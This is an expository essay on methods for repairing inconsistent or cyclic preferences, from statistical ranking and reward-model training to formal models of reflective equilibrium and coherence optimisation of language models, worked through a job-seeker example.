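Reversing that answer multiplies the probability of the whole set by p / (1 − p), so the most probable ranking reverses the least total weight. On this reading, a strength of 6 means a 0.25% chance of error, 3 means 4.7% and 2 means 11.9%. If all six rankings were equally likely at the start, the ranking A, B, C now has a probability of about 69%, and the ranking C, A, B has about 26%.

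Those percentages depend on the assumption that the person has a ranking, so no set of answers could make the calculation show that they don't. Small changes in the ratings can also change the result. If the job-seeker had swapped their two weaker ratings, giving 2 to B over C and 3 to C over A, the recommended job would have been C instead of A.

### Fitting scores by least squares

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give each option a score and try to make the gaps between scores match the strengths. Their method, HodgeRank, minimises the sum of squared errors. For the three jobs, this is:

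(s_A − s_B − 6)² + (s_B − s_C − 3)² + (s_C − s_A − 2)²

When the person has compared every pair once, the solution is easy to work out by hand. For each option, add the margins by which it wins, subtract the margins by which it loses, and divide by the number of options:

- A: (6 − 2) / 3 = 4/3
- B: (3 − 6) / 3 = −1
- C: (2 − 3) / 3 = −1/3

The ranking is A, C, B. It reverses two of the three answers, so neither of the earlier objectives would choose it.

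C overtakes B because of indirect evidence. C beats A by 2 and A beats B by 6, which implies that C beats B by 8, but the job-seeker's direct answer was that B beats C by 3. Least squares gives the indirect comparison half the weight of the direct one, because the indirect comparison relies on two answers and either could be wrong. The weighted average is (½ × 8 − 3) / 1½, or 2/3 in favour of C. If the job-seeker had preferred A to B by less than 4, B would have stayed above C. So the order of B and C depends on how much the person prefers a third job, A, to B.

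That makes sense if strengths are distances on a single scale of value, like differences in height. It is less convincing for this person, whose first comparison sets parents against pay and whose third sets free evenings against parents. The person may have no common unit for these, so adding 6 and 2 may not mean anything.

HodgeRank also shows how much of the conflict the scores fail to explain. It splits each answer into a part that fits the scores and a remainder:

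| Comparison | Answer | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 7/3 | 11/3 |
| B over C | 3 | −2/3 | 11/3 |
| C over A | 2 | −5/3 | 11/3 |

The remainder is a cycle in which all three comparisons have equal strength. Jiang and colleagues measure the inconsistency of a triple by its curl, the sum of the strengths around the loop. Here the curl is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, so each comparison in the remainder has a strength of 11/3. The squares of the original strengths add up to 49, and the remainder accounts for 121/3 of that, or 82%.

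Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the cyclic part is large, they conclude that no reasonable overall ranking exists. By their standard, nobody should use the ranking A, C, B, even though it is the best one by least squares.

The cyclic part can be split into loops among three options and a harmonic part, which contains longer loops that arise when some comparisons are missing. Suppose somebody compares four jobs only in a ring, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. They haven't compared all three pairs in any set of three jobs, so checking triples would not reveal the loop.

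The split can show which parts of a ranking to trust. In Jiang and colleagues' example, food lovers may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second set of foods to the first. The conflicts are then local, and the ranking of one set above the other is sound even though the rankings within each set aren't.

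Squaring the errors is a choice. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising their absolute size, which gives outlying answers less influence. For the three jobs, this method does not single out a ranking. The gaps between scores must add up to zero around the loop, while the answers add up to 11, so the total absolute error is at least 11. Scores giving any of the six rankings can reach that minimum, and so can equal scores for all three jobs.

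### The Bradley–Terry fit

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which also gives each option a score but treats choices as random. The chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i over j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If we read the job-seeker's strengths as log-odds, they would choose A over B 99.75% of the time, B over C 95.26% and C over A 88.08%. When each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores follow the order of expected wins, which are each option's chances of beating the other two added together:

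- A: 0.9975 + 0.1192 = 1.117
- B: 0.0025 + 0.9526 = 0.955
- C: 0.0474 + 0.8808 = 0.928

The ranking is A, B, C, but the fitted preferences are very weak. The model predicts that the person will choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 56% and B over C 51%. It treats the conflict as randomness, so it shows almost no preference between B and C, even though the person almost always picks B.

Least squares and Bradley–Terry rank B and C differently even when both treat the strengths as log-odds. Least squares fits the log-odds directly, so the difference between 6 and 3 has a large effect. Bradley–Terry fits the corresponding probabilities, 99.75% and 95.26%, which are close together, so B's heavy defeat by A counts only a little against it.

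The same disagreement can arise within HodgeRank. Jiang and colleagues list four ways to turn raw data into strengths, including log-odds and the difference between the chances of winning and losing. Least squares ranks the jobs A, C, B with log-odds and A, B, C with differences in probability. The choice determines which job comes second, though a programmer could easily treat it as a technical detail.

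### What a strength of 6 means

| Rule | What a strength of 6 means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Nothing beyond the direction | Three-way tie |
| Least total strength | How likely the answer is to be right | A, B, C |
| Least squares | How much better A is than B | A, C, B |
| Bradley–Terry | How reliably the person picks A over B | A, B, C |

These readings can differ. A person may be certain that one job is slightly better than another, or only suspect that it is far better. An adviser could rule out some of the objectives by asking which the person meant.

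It would not settle everything, though, because Street's depth condition depends on how central a judgement is to the person's other judgements as well as on its strength. The preference for free evenings has the lowest rating here, but it may support the person's marriage, health and friendships, and none of the objectives would measure that.

### Correcting for a known bias

The objectives described so far give no reason to expect errors in one direction more than another. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) instead corrects for biases with a known direction. The paper is about utility elicitation, in which an analyst asks a person about gambles to find out how much they value different outcomes.

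With one method, certainty equivalence, people consider a gamble and name the sure outcome they would find equally good. With another, probability equivalence, they consider a sure outcome and name the chance of winning that would make a gamble equally good. In expected utility theory, a gamble's value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. If people followed this theory, both methods would give the same results, but in practice the results differ systematically.

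The correction uses prospect theory, which describes how people respond to risk, including their tendency to misjudge probabilities. Suppose someone considers £30 for certain as good as a 50% chance of £100. An analyst who assumes expected utility would conclude that £30 is worth half as much to them as £100. But if the person treats a 50% chance as though it were 42%, a typical estimate of how people weigh it, £30 is worth only 42% as much to them as £100.

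In an experiment, this kind of correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose it for cases where the analyst cannot work through the biases with the person.

This kind of repair can alter every answer, even those that conflict with no others, because the theory implies that they are all biased. It doesn't aim for the smallest change. It can also rely on evidence about how people in general make mistakes, which may not fit this person.

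The three jobs involve no gambles, but another theory of error could identify which answer to reverse. If people overrate pay when they see two salaries side by side, the suspect answer is B over C, and reversing it gives C, A, B. If people exaggerate their devotion to their parents in front of an adviser, the suspect answer is A over B, and reversing it gives B, C, A. Bleichrodt and colleagues could test their correction by checking whether it brought two methods into agreement. That test isn't possible with only three comparisons, because reversing any one of them makes the set consistent.

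### Keeping only what nothing contests

Some economists keep the comparisons that the rest of the data don't contradict and leave the other options unranked, so they don't have to choose which comparison to give up.

In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Apesteguia and Ballester explain that this rule cannot produce a cycle if the data include a choice from every possible set of options. But the job-seeker has chosen only from pairs. They have never taken B when they could have had A, C when they could have had B, or A when they could have had C, so the rule returns their cycle unchanged.

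Having the person choose from all three jobs would break the cycle. If they pick B, they have chosen it with A available, so A no longer ranks above B. The rule keeps B above C and C above A, and leaves A and B unranked against each other. B is then the only job with nothing above it.

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a stricter test that also uses comparisons with third options. It ranks x above y only if x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, and every option at least as good as x is also at least as good as y. Nishimura shows that this is the only rule with a certain set of sensible properties. Among the three jobs, A does not rank above B, because B beats C and A does not. The other two comparisons fail in the same way, so the rule leaves the three jobs unranked against each other. If we add a fourth job that the person likes less than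 the other three, the rule places it last and still does not rank A, B and C.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, apply a similar idea to gambles. They keep the largest transitive part of a person's preferences that also satisfies the Independence Axiom. This axiom requires that a person who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

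These rules avoid some unsupported commitments by leaving gaps, but they can also give badly wrong results. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, applied here to 100 choices, a person picks x over y 49 times and y over z 49 times. They also pick y from all three options once and z over x once.

The swaps index treats the last two choices as mistakes and returns the ranking x, y, z. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks z above x because the person has never chosen x when z was available, although they have had only two chances. The transitive core ranks y above x, even though the person chose x all 49 times they were offered only x and y. Neither of the last two rules depends on how often a choice occurs, so one slip can count as much as 49 considered choices.

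### Repair inside a training pipeline

Developers of language models face the same problem with millions of comparisons, some from people and many from other models. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024), in *ContraSolver*, repaired a language model's judgements of its own responses. The model compared several responses to the same prompt in pairs, and the probability it gave to each preference served as its confidence. The algorithm then worked in four steps:

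1. Link all the responses using the most confident comparisons, without forming any loops.
2. Go through the remaining comparisons and mark as contradictory any that would complete a cycle. Mark the other comparisons in that cycle as useful for training.
3. Add the most confident remaining comparison that tells the algorithm something new about the order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no comparisons remain.

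If we treat the job-seeker's strengths as confidence, ContraSolver keeps A over B and B over C, then marks C over A as contradictory. This gives the ranking A, B, C, which is also the ranking we get by reversing the least total strength.

The two methods can differ when cycles overlap. Suppose a model prefers response W to X with 90% confidence. Two other responses, Y and Z, each beat W with 85% confidence and lose to X with 80% confidence. Reversing only the preference for W over X would remove every cycle. ContraSolver keeps that preference because it has the highest confidence, and marks both 80% preferences as contradictory. The designers assumed that one confident judgement should outweigh any number of less confident ones.

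Reversing all the contradictory comparisons would leave no cycles. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the confident comparisons that had conflicted with them, not on the reversed versions, hoping that the contradictory comparisons would change as a result. This worked only partly. On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share with contradictions fell from 13.3% to 10.4% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna-7B, two small models from 2023.

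The models also got better at their tasks, but removing contradictions explains only part of the improvement. Llama-2's success rate at continuing film reviews in a positive tone rose from 52.7% to 87.2%. Training on the same number of randomly selected comparisons raised it to 79.5%, so most of the gain came simply from training on the model's own judgements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their assumption that confident preferences are more reliable.

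### Checking answers against a reference

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human judgement to decide which comparisons to overrule. They collected 40 million pairs of responses, each labelled to show which response was better, and trained a family of reward models on 26 million of them.

In the first stage, human annotators checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. Over eight rounds, this produced about a million pairs.

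The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers compared the label on each remaining pair with the preference predicted by a reward model from the first stage. They kept the pair if the two matched and otherwise used language models to judge it again. They also trained a separate reward model on human-verified data alone and used agreement with it as another filter.

They found that discarded pairs were still useful with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Their best model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million selected pairs, and 88.6 when they added reversed pairs from the other 14 million. Human checking seems to have mattered a lot. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

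Liu and colleagues check each label against a reference built from other people's judgements, whereas every repair of the job-seeker's cycle is based on conflicts among one person's own answers. Their method can therefore reverse a label that is consistent with everything else the labeller believes. This is reasonable when the question is whether some code runs or a claim is true, but on matters of taste it replaces one person's preference with another's.

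In practice, the second stage directly overruled few people, because the researchers had put all the pairs originally labelled by humans into the first stage. The higher benchmark scores are good evidence that the new models predict the benchmarks' labels better, but they don't show that the people whose labels were reversed would agree with the change.

### Training without removing the cycle

Developers can also keep the cycle and change the goal of training. Nash learning from human feedback first trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, without assigning a score to either. It then looks for a policy (a way of choosing responses) that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two copies of the language model each produce a response and the one people prefer wins.

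When preferences run in a circle, the equilibrium is usually a mixture, as in rock-paper-scissors. With the job-seeker's preferences read as log-odds, the chance of picking each job is proportional to the margin in the comparison between the other two:

| Job | Comparison between the other two | Margin (chance of winning minus chance of losing) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B over C | 0.905 | 34% |
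| B | C over A | 0.762 | 29% |
| C | A over B | 0.995 | 37% |

The equilibrium gives C the largest share, although Bradley–Terry ranks it last, because C is the job that beats A, and A beats B so reliably that B is a poor choice. In real training, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model would shift these shares.

In an October 2026 survey, Zeng and colleagues argue that dropping the Bradley–Terry model lets developers learn from people who disagree without discarding anybody's data. They report that, on a summarisation task, a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

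The main drawback is that training is harder, because each copy of the model is adapting to the other and simple methods can keep circling instead of converging. Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer algorithm, EGPO, whose final policy converges to the equilibrium. Zeng and colleagues still present reward models and direct training on preference pairs as the standard techniques, and both normally assume Bradley–Terry.

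A mixture can suit a language model that answers many people with different tastes. It is less helpful to the job-seeker, who can accept only one offer and would in effect be choosing it by lottery.

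## Does a formal model of reflective equilibrium settle which judgement gives way?

A second job-seeker has offers for the same three jobs. They prefer A, the job near their parents, to both B and C, and they prefer B to C. These comparisons form a ranking, so an algorithm that looks for cycles would find nothing to repair. But this person also believes that a better-paid job is always better. B pays the most and A the least, so that principle ranks the jobs B, C, A and contradicts the two comparisons that favour A. The person has to give up either the principle or those two comparisons. An algorithm that takes only comparisons as input would miss this conflict.

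A person's principles can also help repair their preferences. If the first job-seeker, whose comparisons formed a cycle, believes that caring for their parents matters more than free evenings, they have a reason of their own to reverse their preference for C over A.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Philosophers usually handle such conflicts by seeking reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman described in 1955 using the rules of logic. We justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the particular inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by showing that they fit our rules. Goodman thought this circularity was virtuous. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, quotes his instructions for resolving a conflict: amend a rule if it yields an inference "we are unwilling to accept", and reject an inference if it violates a rule "we are unwilling to amend".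 These instructions don't help someone who is equally unwilling to do either.

John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, philosophers may change a principle to fit their judgements about examples, or change a judgement to save an appealing principle.

Judgements are the convictions a person starts with, and principles are the claims they use to organise those convictions. Judgements are often about particular cases but can be general, such as the conviction that killing is always wrong. A person reaches narrow reflective equilibrium when their judgements and principles fit together. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires both to fit background theories, such as probability theory, which usually stay fixed and rule out some combinations of judgements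 and principles.

### A model with three weights

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into a computer model. It has three parts:

- **The topic** is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations among them.
- **The commitments** are the sentences a person accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can conflict in less obvious ways.
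- **The theory** is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as its principles. Its content is everything that follows from them.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three desiderata. If the list has N sentences, not counting negations, the formulas are:

- Account: A = 1 − (a/N)²
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (f/N)²

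Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. The value a is the sum of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which the person has no commitment. Systematicity is higher for theories that imply a lot from a few principles. Here p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle always scores 1. Faithfulness measures how far the person has moved from their initial commitments, and f is the number of those commitments they have dropped or reversed. New commitments do not increase f.

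An achievement function combines the three scores:

Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F

The weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The combination with the highest Z is the global optimum. It is a full equilibrium if the person's commitments are also exactly what the theory implies.

### How the weights decide the job-seeker's case

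The second job-seeker's topic has four sentences: the pay principle, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C. The job-seeker starts out committed to all four. The logical relations include transitivity and the ranking that follows from the pay principle. If we assume no two jobs are equally good, rejecting A ≻ B means accepting B ≻ A.

The person could adopt the pay principle as their theory, or they could adopt A ≻ B and B ≻ C, which together imply A ≻ C. In the model, a comparison can serve as a principle. The table shows the scores if they then bring all their commitments into line with the theory, using two sets of weights, in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness:

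| | Theory: the pay principle | Theory: A ≻ B and B ≻ C |
|---|---|---|
| Given up | A ≻ B and A ≻ C | The pay principle |
| Final ranking | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.9375 |
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Z with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | **0.975** | 0.972 |
| Z with weights 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.950 | **0.966** |

With a faithfulness weight of 0.10, the person should give up two comparisons and take job B, but with a weight of 0.20, they should give up the principle and take job A. In each case, no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher.

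The pay principle has the advantage of being one principle instead of two, but keeping it means giving up two initial commitments instead of one. Of these two outcomes, the one that keeps the pay principle ranks higher only if systematicity has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. With systematicity weighted at 0.35, raising the faithfulness weight from 0.10 to 0.12 changes the recommended job, even though nothing about the person has changed.

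### The best state and the state the person reaches

Finding the global optimum means comparing every possible combination of commitments and theory. Goodman and Rawls had in mind something more gradual, in which a person works back and forth. Beisbart and colleagues model this as a process that starts from the initial commitments:

1. Choose the theory that gives the highest Z with the current commitments.
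2. Choose the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory.
3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

When several options tie, the program keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. Z never falls from one step to the next, and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always stops at a fixed point.

A fixed point need not be a global optimum, as the job-seeker's case shows. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the best combination keeps the pay principle and scores 0.975. But in the first step, the job-seeker still has all four initial commitments. The pay principle contradicts two of them, while the theory made of comparisons contradicts only one, which outweighs its lower systematicity. So the job-seeker chooses the comparisons as their theory and, in the second step, gives up the pay principle. No further change improves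 the score, so they stop at 0.972. Following the steps therefore leads to job A, even though the best state under the same weights supports job B.

Beisbart and colleagues mostly treat the process as a means of reaching the best state, which the job-seeker has not reached. They acknowledge the alternative view that following the right steps justifies the result. A modeller has to choose between these views before the program can recommend a job.

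In the simulations, the fixed points were usually global optima. The simulations used a topic with seven sentences, in which sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. From 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points were global optima, and 75% of those were full equilibria. Varying the weights at random instead, with four chosen sets of commitments, gave figures of 88% and 65%.

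Freivogel repeated the first test with new code and got similar results, 93.0% and 74.8%. He then swapped the weights for account and faithfulness, giving faithfulness 0.35 and account 0.10. Now 97.8% of the fixed points were global optima, but only 5.1% of those were full equilibria. The process reached the highest score more often, but the state with that score was usually one in which the person's commitments and theory didn't match.

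One of the chosen cases shows why. A person starts with commitments 2, 3, 4 and 5, which conflict because 2 implies that 4 is false. With the original weights, they adopt sentence 1 as their theory, since it implies 3, 4 and 5, and they give up 2. With the swapped weights, the state that the model ranks best still has sentence 1 as its theory, but the person also keeps 2, which contradicts it. Faithfulness now has more weight than account, so keeping a commitment that the theory rejects lowers the score less than dropping it would.

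### When several equilibria are equally good

Fixing the weights does not always produce a single answer. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' cases, a person starts with commitments 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They can adopt sentence 1 and give up 6 and 7, or adopt sentence 2 and give up 3 and 4. Both results have the same score. The program's random choices determine which result the person reaches, and therefore which commitments they give up.

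Later simulations tested how common this is, using 13,000 randomly generated logical structures, two random sets of initial commitments for each, and weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 23% of those led to more than one. In these cases the person, the logic and the weights were the same, and only the way of breaking ties differed.

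Different starting points led to agreement less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one. The starting points were random, so real people who share a culture might well agree more often. The process did reduce disagreement. Only 7% of the pairs that ended in full equilibria had compatible initial commitments, while 31% of the resulting pairs of equilibria were compatible.

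The model in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) has the same difficulty, although it uses no weights. In this model, a person considers one case at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how much another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. If the person's intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the central case or the tolerance.

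Suppose the centre is YYYN, the tolerance allows one difference, and the person feels that NYYY should also count. NYYY differs from the centre in two features, so the person could include it by moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY. Both moves change one feature, but they lead to different verdicts on later cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model to make equilibrium easy to reach, and every simulated person reached one. But even simulated people who shared many intuitions, starting principles and strategies could reach different equilibria.

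### Who should set the weights?

Beisbart and colleagues offer three possible ways to choose the weights. One set of weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, and philosophers could then look for the set that gives the most plausible results. The right weights might instead depend on the topic. Or each person might choose their own, though Beisbart and colleagues warn that the method would then give little specific advice and could seem arbitrary.

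Only the third answer leaves the choice to the person whose attitudes conflict. But few people have a view on whether systematicity should count for 0.35 or 0.55, and someone asked to choose would probably form one on the spot. If they try several settings and keep the one whose recommendation they like, they have chosen directly between the principle and the comparisons rather than using the weights to decide.

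The form of the penalties is also a setting, along with the weights. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the model. Two of them replace the squared penalties with linear ones, so each extra misfit adds the same penalty. In their *Summary*, they describe a sharp "tipping line" in these two versions. If account has more weight than faithfulness, the best state always has commitments that match the theory exactly. If faithfulness has more weight, the person keeps every initial commitment, whether or not the theory supports it.

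If an initial commitment doesn't fit the theory, keeping it adds a penalty set by the account weight, and dropping it adds one set by the faithfulness weight. With linear penalties, whichever is smaller for one such commitment is smaller for all of them. Squaring makes each additional misfit of the same kind add a larger penalty, so the best state may keep some commitments and drop others. In both versions, which theory scores best still depends on the exact weights. Freivogel and Cacean found no version that was best by every test, and they report that performance often depends heavily on the weights.

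The original model also treats all commitments alike. The job-seeker may be certain that A is better than B and only mildly attached to the pay principle, but the model counts each as one sentence. Beisbart and colleagues say that it would be straightforward to add strengths of commitment, and that they left them out to keep the number of settings low. Adding them would bring in something that does come from the person, although how firmly someone holds a judgement is only part of how entrenched it is.

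### Letting the person's own credences choose

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén proposed a model of reflective equilibrium that needs no weights for faithfulness or systematicity. In this model, a person's judgements are their credences, or how likely they think each claim is to be true. Accepting a theory is a separate, all-or-nothing attitude. It means being prepared to use the theory as a premise when deciding what to think or do.

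The simplest way to connect credence and acceptance would be to accept every claim with a credence above some threshold, such as 75%. Dellsén rejects this because a person could then accept an argument's premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Someone with 80% credence in each of two independent claims would accept both, but not the claim that both are true, which has a probability of only 64%.

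Dellsén instead compares comprehensive theories, each of which answers every question the person has about a topic. A person is in reflective equilibrium if two conditions hold:

1. Their credences obey the laws of probability.
2. Everything they accept follows from a comprehensive theory that, by their own credences, is more probable than any other.

Suppose the second job-seeker has a 45% credence that the ranking A, B, C is right and the pay principle is wrong, a 30% credence in the pay principle, and the other 25% spread over several other theories. They should accept the ranking A, B, C and reject the principle. If the first two figures were swapped, the job-seeker should keep the principle and accept the ranking B, C, A. Since the credences are the job-seeker's own, the modeller no longer seems to make the choice.

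However, the model applies only once the credences are coherent. Suppose the job-seeker is 90% sure of the pay principle and 90% sure that A is better than B. The principle implies that B is better than A, so coherent credences in the two can't add up to more than 100%. The person could lower their credence in the principle to 10%, lower their credence in the comparison to 10%, or lower both to 50%. Each change produces a coherent pair, but the first two lead to opposite recommendations. Dellsén describes equilibrium but not how to reach it, and hopes that research on measuring incoherence will supply the missing step, in which one judgement gives way to another.

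The result can also depend on which questions the person considers. Suppose the job-seeker also starts to wonder whether A's main advantage is the people who work there or its distance from their parents. The theory with 45% credence now splits in two, with perhaps 23% for the parents and 22% for the colleagues. Neither matters on the pay principle, so that theory does not split, and its 30% makes it the most probable. The job-seeker should now accept that B is better than A, although they think this no more likely than before.

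Dellsén mentions a stricter option that requires the winning theory to be much more probable than its rivals. This could stop the job-seeker from switching, but somebody would have to decide how much more probable is enough. The questions are supposed to be the person's own, but in practice an algorithm's designer would probably write at least some of them. Dellsén's model gives the person control over the final choice among theories, but leaves open the earlier choices about how to repair their credences and how finely to divide the theories.

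### Does equilibrium only tidy up prejudice?

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium changes too little. Freivogel quotes Richard Brandt's 1985 objection that it seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". A person can often remove a contradiction by dropping one belief and then find principles to fit the rest.

In a well-known example from 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett describe a gambler who bets on 23 at roulette because it hasn't come up for a long time. He also accepts the general principle that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to occur. His judgement and his principle agree, but both are wrong.

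Defenders have two main replies. The first is that the gambler's equilibrium is too narrow, because he hasn't taken account of probability theory, which contradicts his principle. The second is that reflective equilibrium requires more than consistency. A person who looks for a systematic theory may adopt a new principle that leads them to give up several of their initial judgements.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the second reply with 11,250 simulations of Beisbart and colleagues' model, comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of the person's own commitments that implies the rest and changes as little as possible. The other leaves consistent commitments alone and drops one at random if they are inconsistent. With one set of weights, the model moved further from the starting point than the first procedure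 and preserved fewer inconsistencies than the second. With another set, it did worse than both. The weights that worked well generally put heavy emphasis on account and systematicity, so the reply succeeds only if the modeller has already chosen weights that favour change.

The objection is less serious for coherence-based correction than it looks. According to Street's theory, a person with coherent prejudices has made no mistake, just as the coherent Caligula has made none, whereas the gambler is wrong about roulette.

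The second reply is a bigger problem here than the objection. Systematicity is a virtue of theories, but a person may not care whether one principle or two can summarise their preferences about jobs. In the best state under the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use, the second job-seeker gives up two comparisons about their own life and keeps a general claim about pay. Someone who wants to live by simple rules might recognise that they were committed to this all along, but for anyone else, the simplicity of the rule is the modeller's reason for taking job B.

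## What happens when language models carry out the correction?

To run a formal model of reflective equilibrium, someone first has to list the sentences a person might accept and work out how they are logically related. A language model could do much of that work. Given a person's opinions in their own words, it could point out two that conflict and suggest a principle that fits most of the others.

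Most research on language models and coherence has other goals, though. Some researchers try to make a model's beliefs coherent so that it answers more questions correctly, and others test whether a model's values are coherent. Only a few have directly served the constructivist ideal of correcting people from within their own standpoint, by using models to help users work out what they value. The other research still matters here because a model's beliefs and values can affect the help it gives.

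### Making a model's beliefs coherent

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat a model's answers to a set of questions as a package. The coherence of a package depends on how probable the model finds the whole of it:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

A package scores well if its answers are easy to predict from one another. In one example, a model predicts that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and that the other 70% avoid mayonnaise and divide equally among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent package, because 30% of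 people choose it and only 17.5% choose each of the others.

With many questions, there are too many packages to check them all. The algorithm therefore changes one answer at a time:

1. Start with an answer to every question.
2. Pick a question at random.
3. Show the model the current answers to all the other questions, and have it answer this one again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

This is a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. If it runs long enough, it visits more coherent packages more often. Qiu and colleagues see the result as a kind of reflective equilibrium, and argue that seeking it makes a model more accurate.

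They tested a faster version on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, using 100 school maths problems at a time. In each round, the model saw a random quarter of its current answers and answered the rest again. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, although nobody told it which answers were right. On 200 problems left out of the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompting, so the algorithm may have brought out an ability the model already had.

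That would fit the theory. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model has already learned a lot in training about which answers are true, and that making its answers cohere draws on what it learned. This requires the true set of answers to be more coherent than a typical set, as measured by the model's own probabilities. If it isn't, the algorithm may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) defines coherence more narrowly. A model is coherent if it gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, to questions that mean the same thing. The paper's method, called a projection, replaces an incoherent model with the closest coherent one.

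Suppose a model recommends job A 80% of the time under one wording of a question and 40% of the time under another. If both wordings are equally common and we measure closeness by squared distance, the closest coherent model recommends job A 60% of the time under both. Mohri and colleagues prove that this kind of projection always brings the model closer to the ideal model if the ideal model is also coherent. In this example, the total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32 if the ideal model always recommends job A, and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it never does.

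### Do gains in accuracy carry over to values?

A more accurate model should help in some cases. For example, it is more likely to tell Street's traveller to Rome that she needs a plane. But accuracy can't settle a conflict like Beth's, because there is no answer key for which of her judgements she should give up.

Mohri and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on what the ideal is, so it applies without anyone knowing the right answers, to values as well as to facts. In the example, the error falls by exactly 0.08 whether the ideal model always recommends job A or never does. The projection therefore removes the inconsistency without giving any evidence about which job is better.

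The result also depends on how we measure the corrected model's closeness to the original. Suppose the original recommends job A 99%, 30% and 20% of the time for three equally common wordings of the same question. Minimizing squared distance gives a coherent model that recommends it 50% of the time. Minimizing relative entropy, another standard measure that the theory allows, gives 69%. Someone also has to decide which questions mean the same thing, which is much harder for moral questions than for arithmetic.

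Qiu and colleagues' method also depends on an answer key to decide when to stop. In the maths test, accuracy usually peaked before the last round. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, about ten points above the final result. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy or some other desirable property starts to fall, but a person revising their values has no such score to check.

The definition of coherence is a bigger problem. Someone who likes mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries has no conflict to repair, but the algorithm would favour mayonnaise on both because more people like that combination. By this definition, unusual values are less coherent than common ones. Street's Caligula, who is ideally coherent, would probably get a low coherence score from a model trained on ordinary people's writing.

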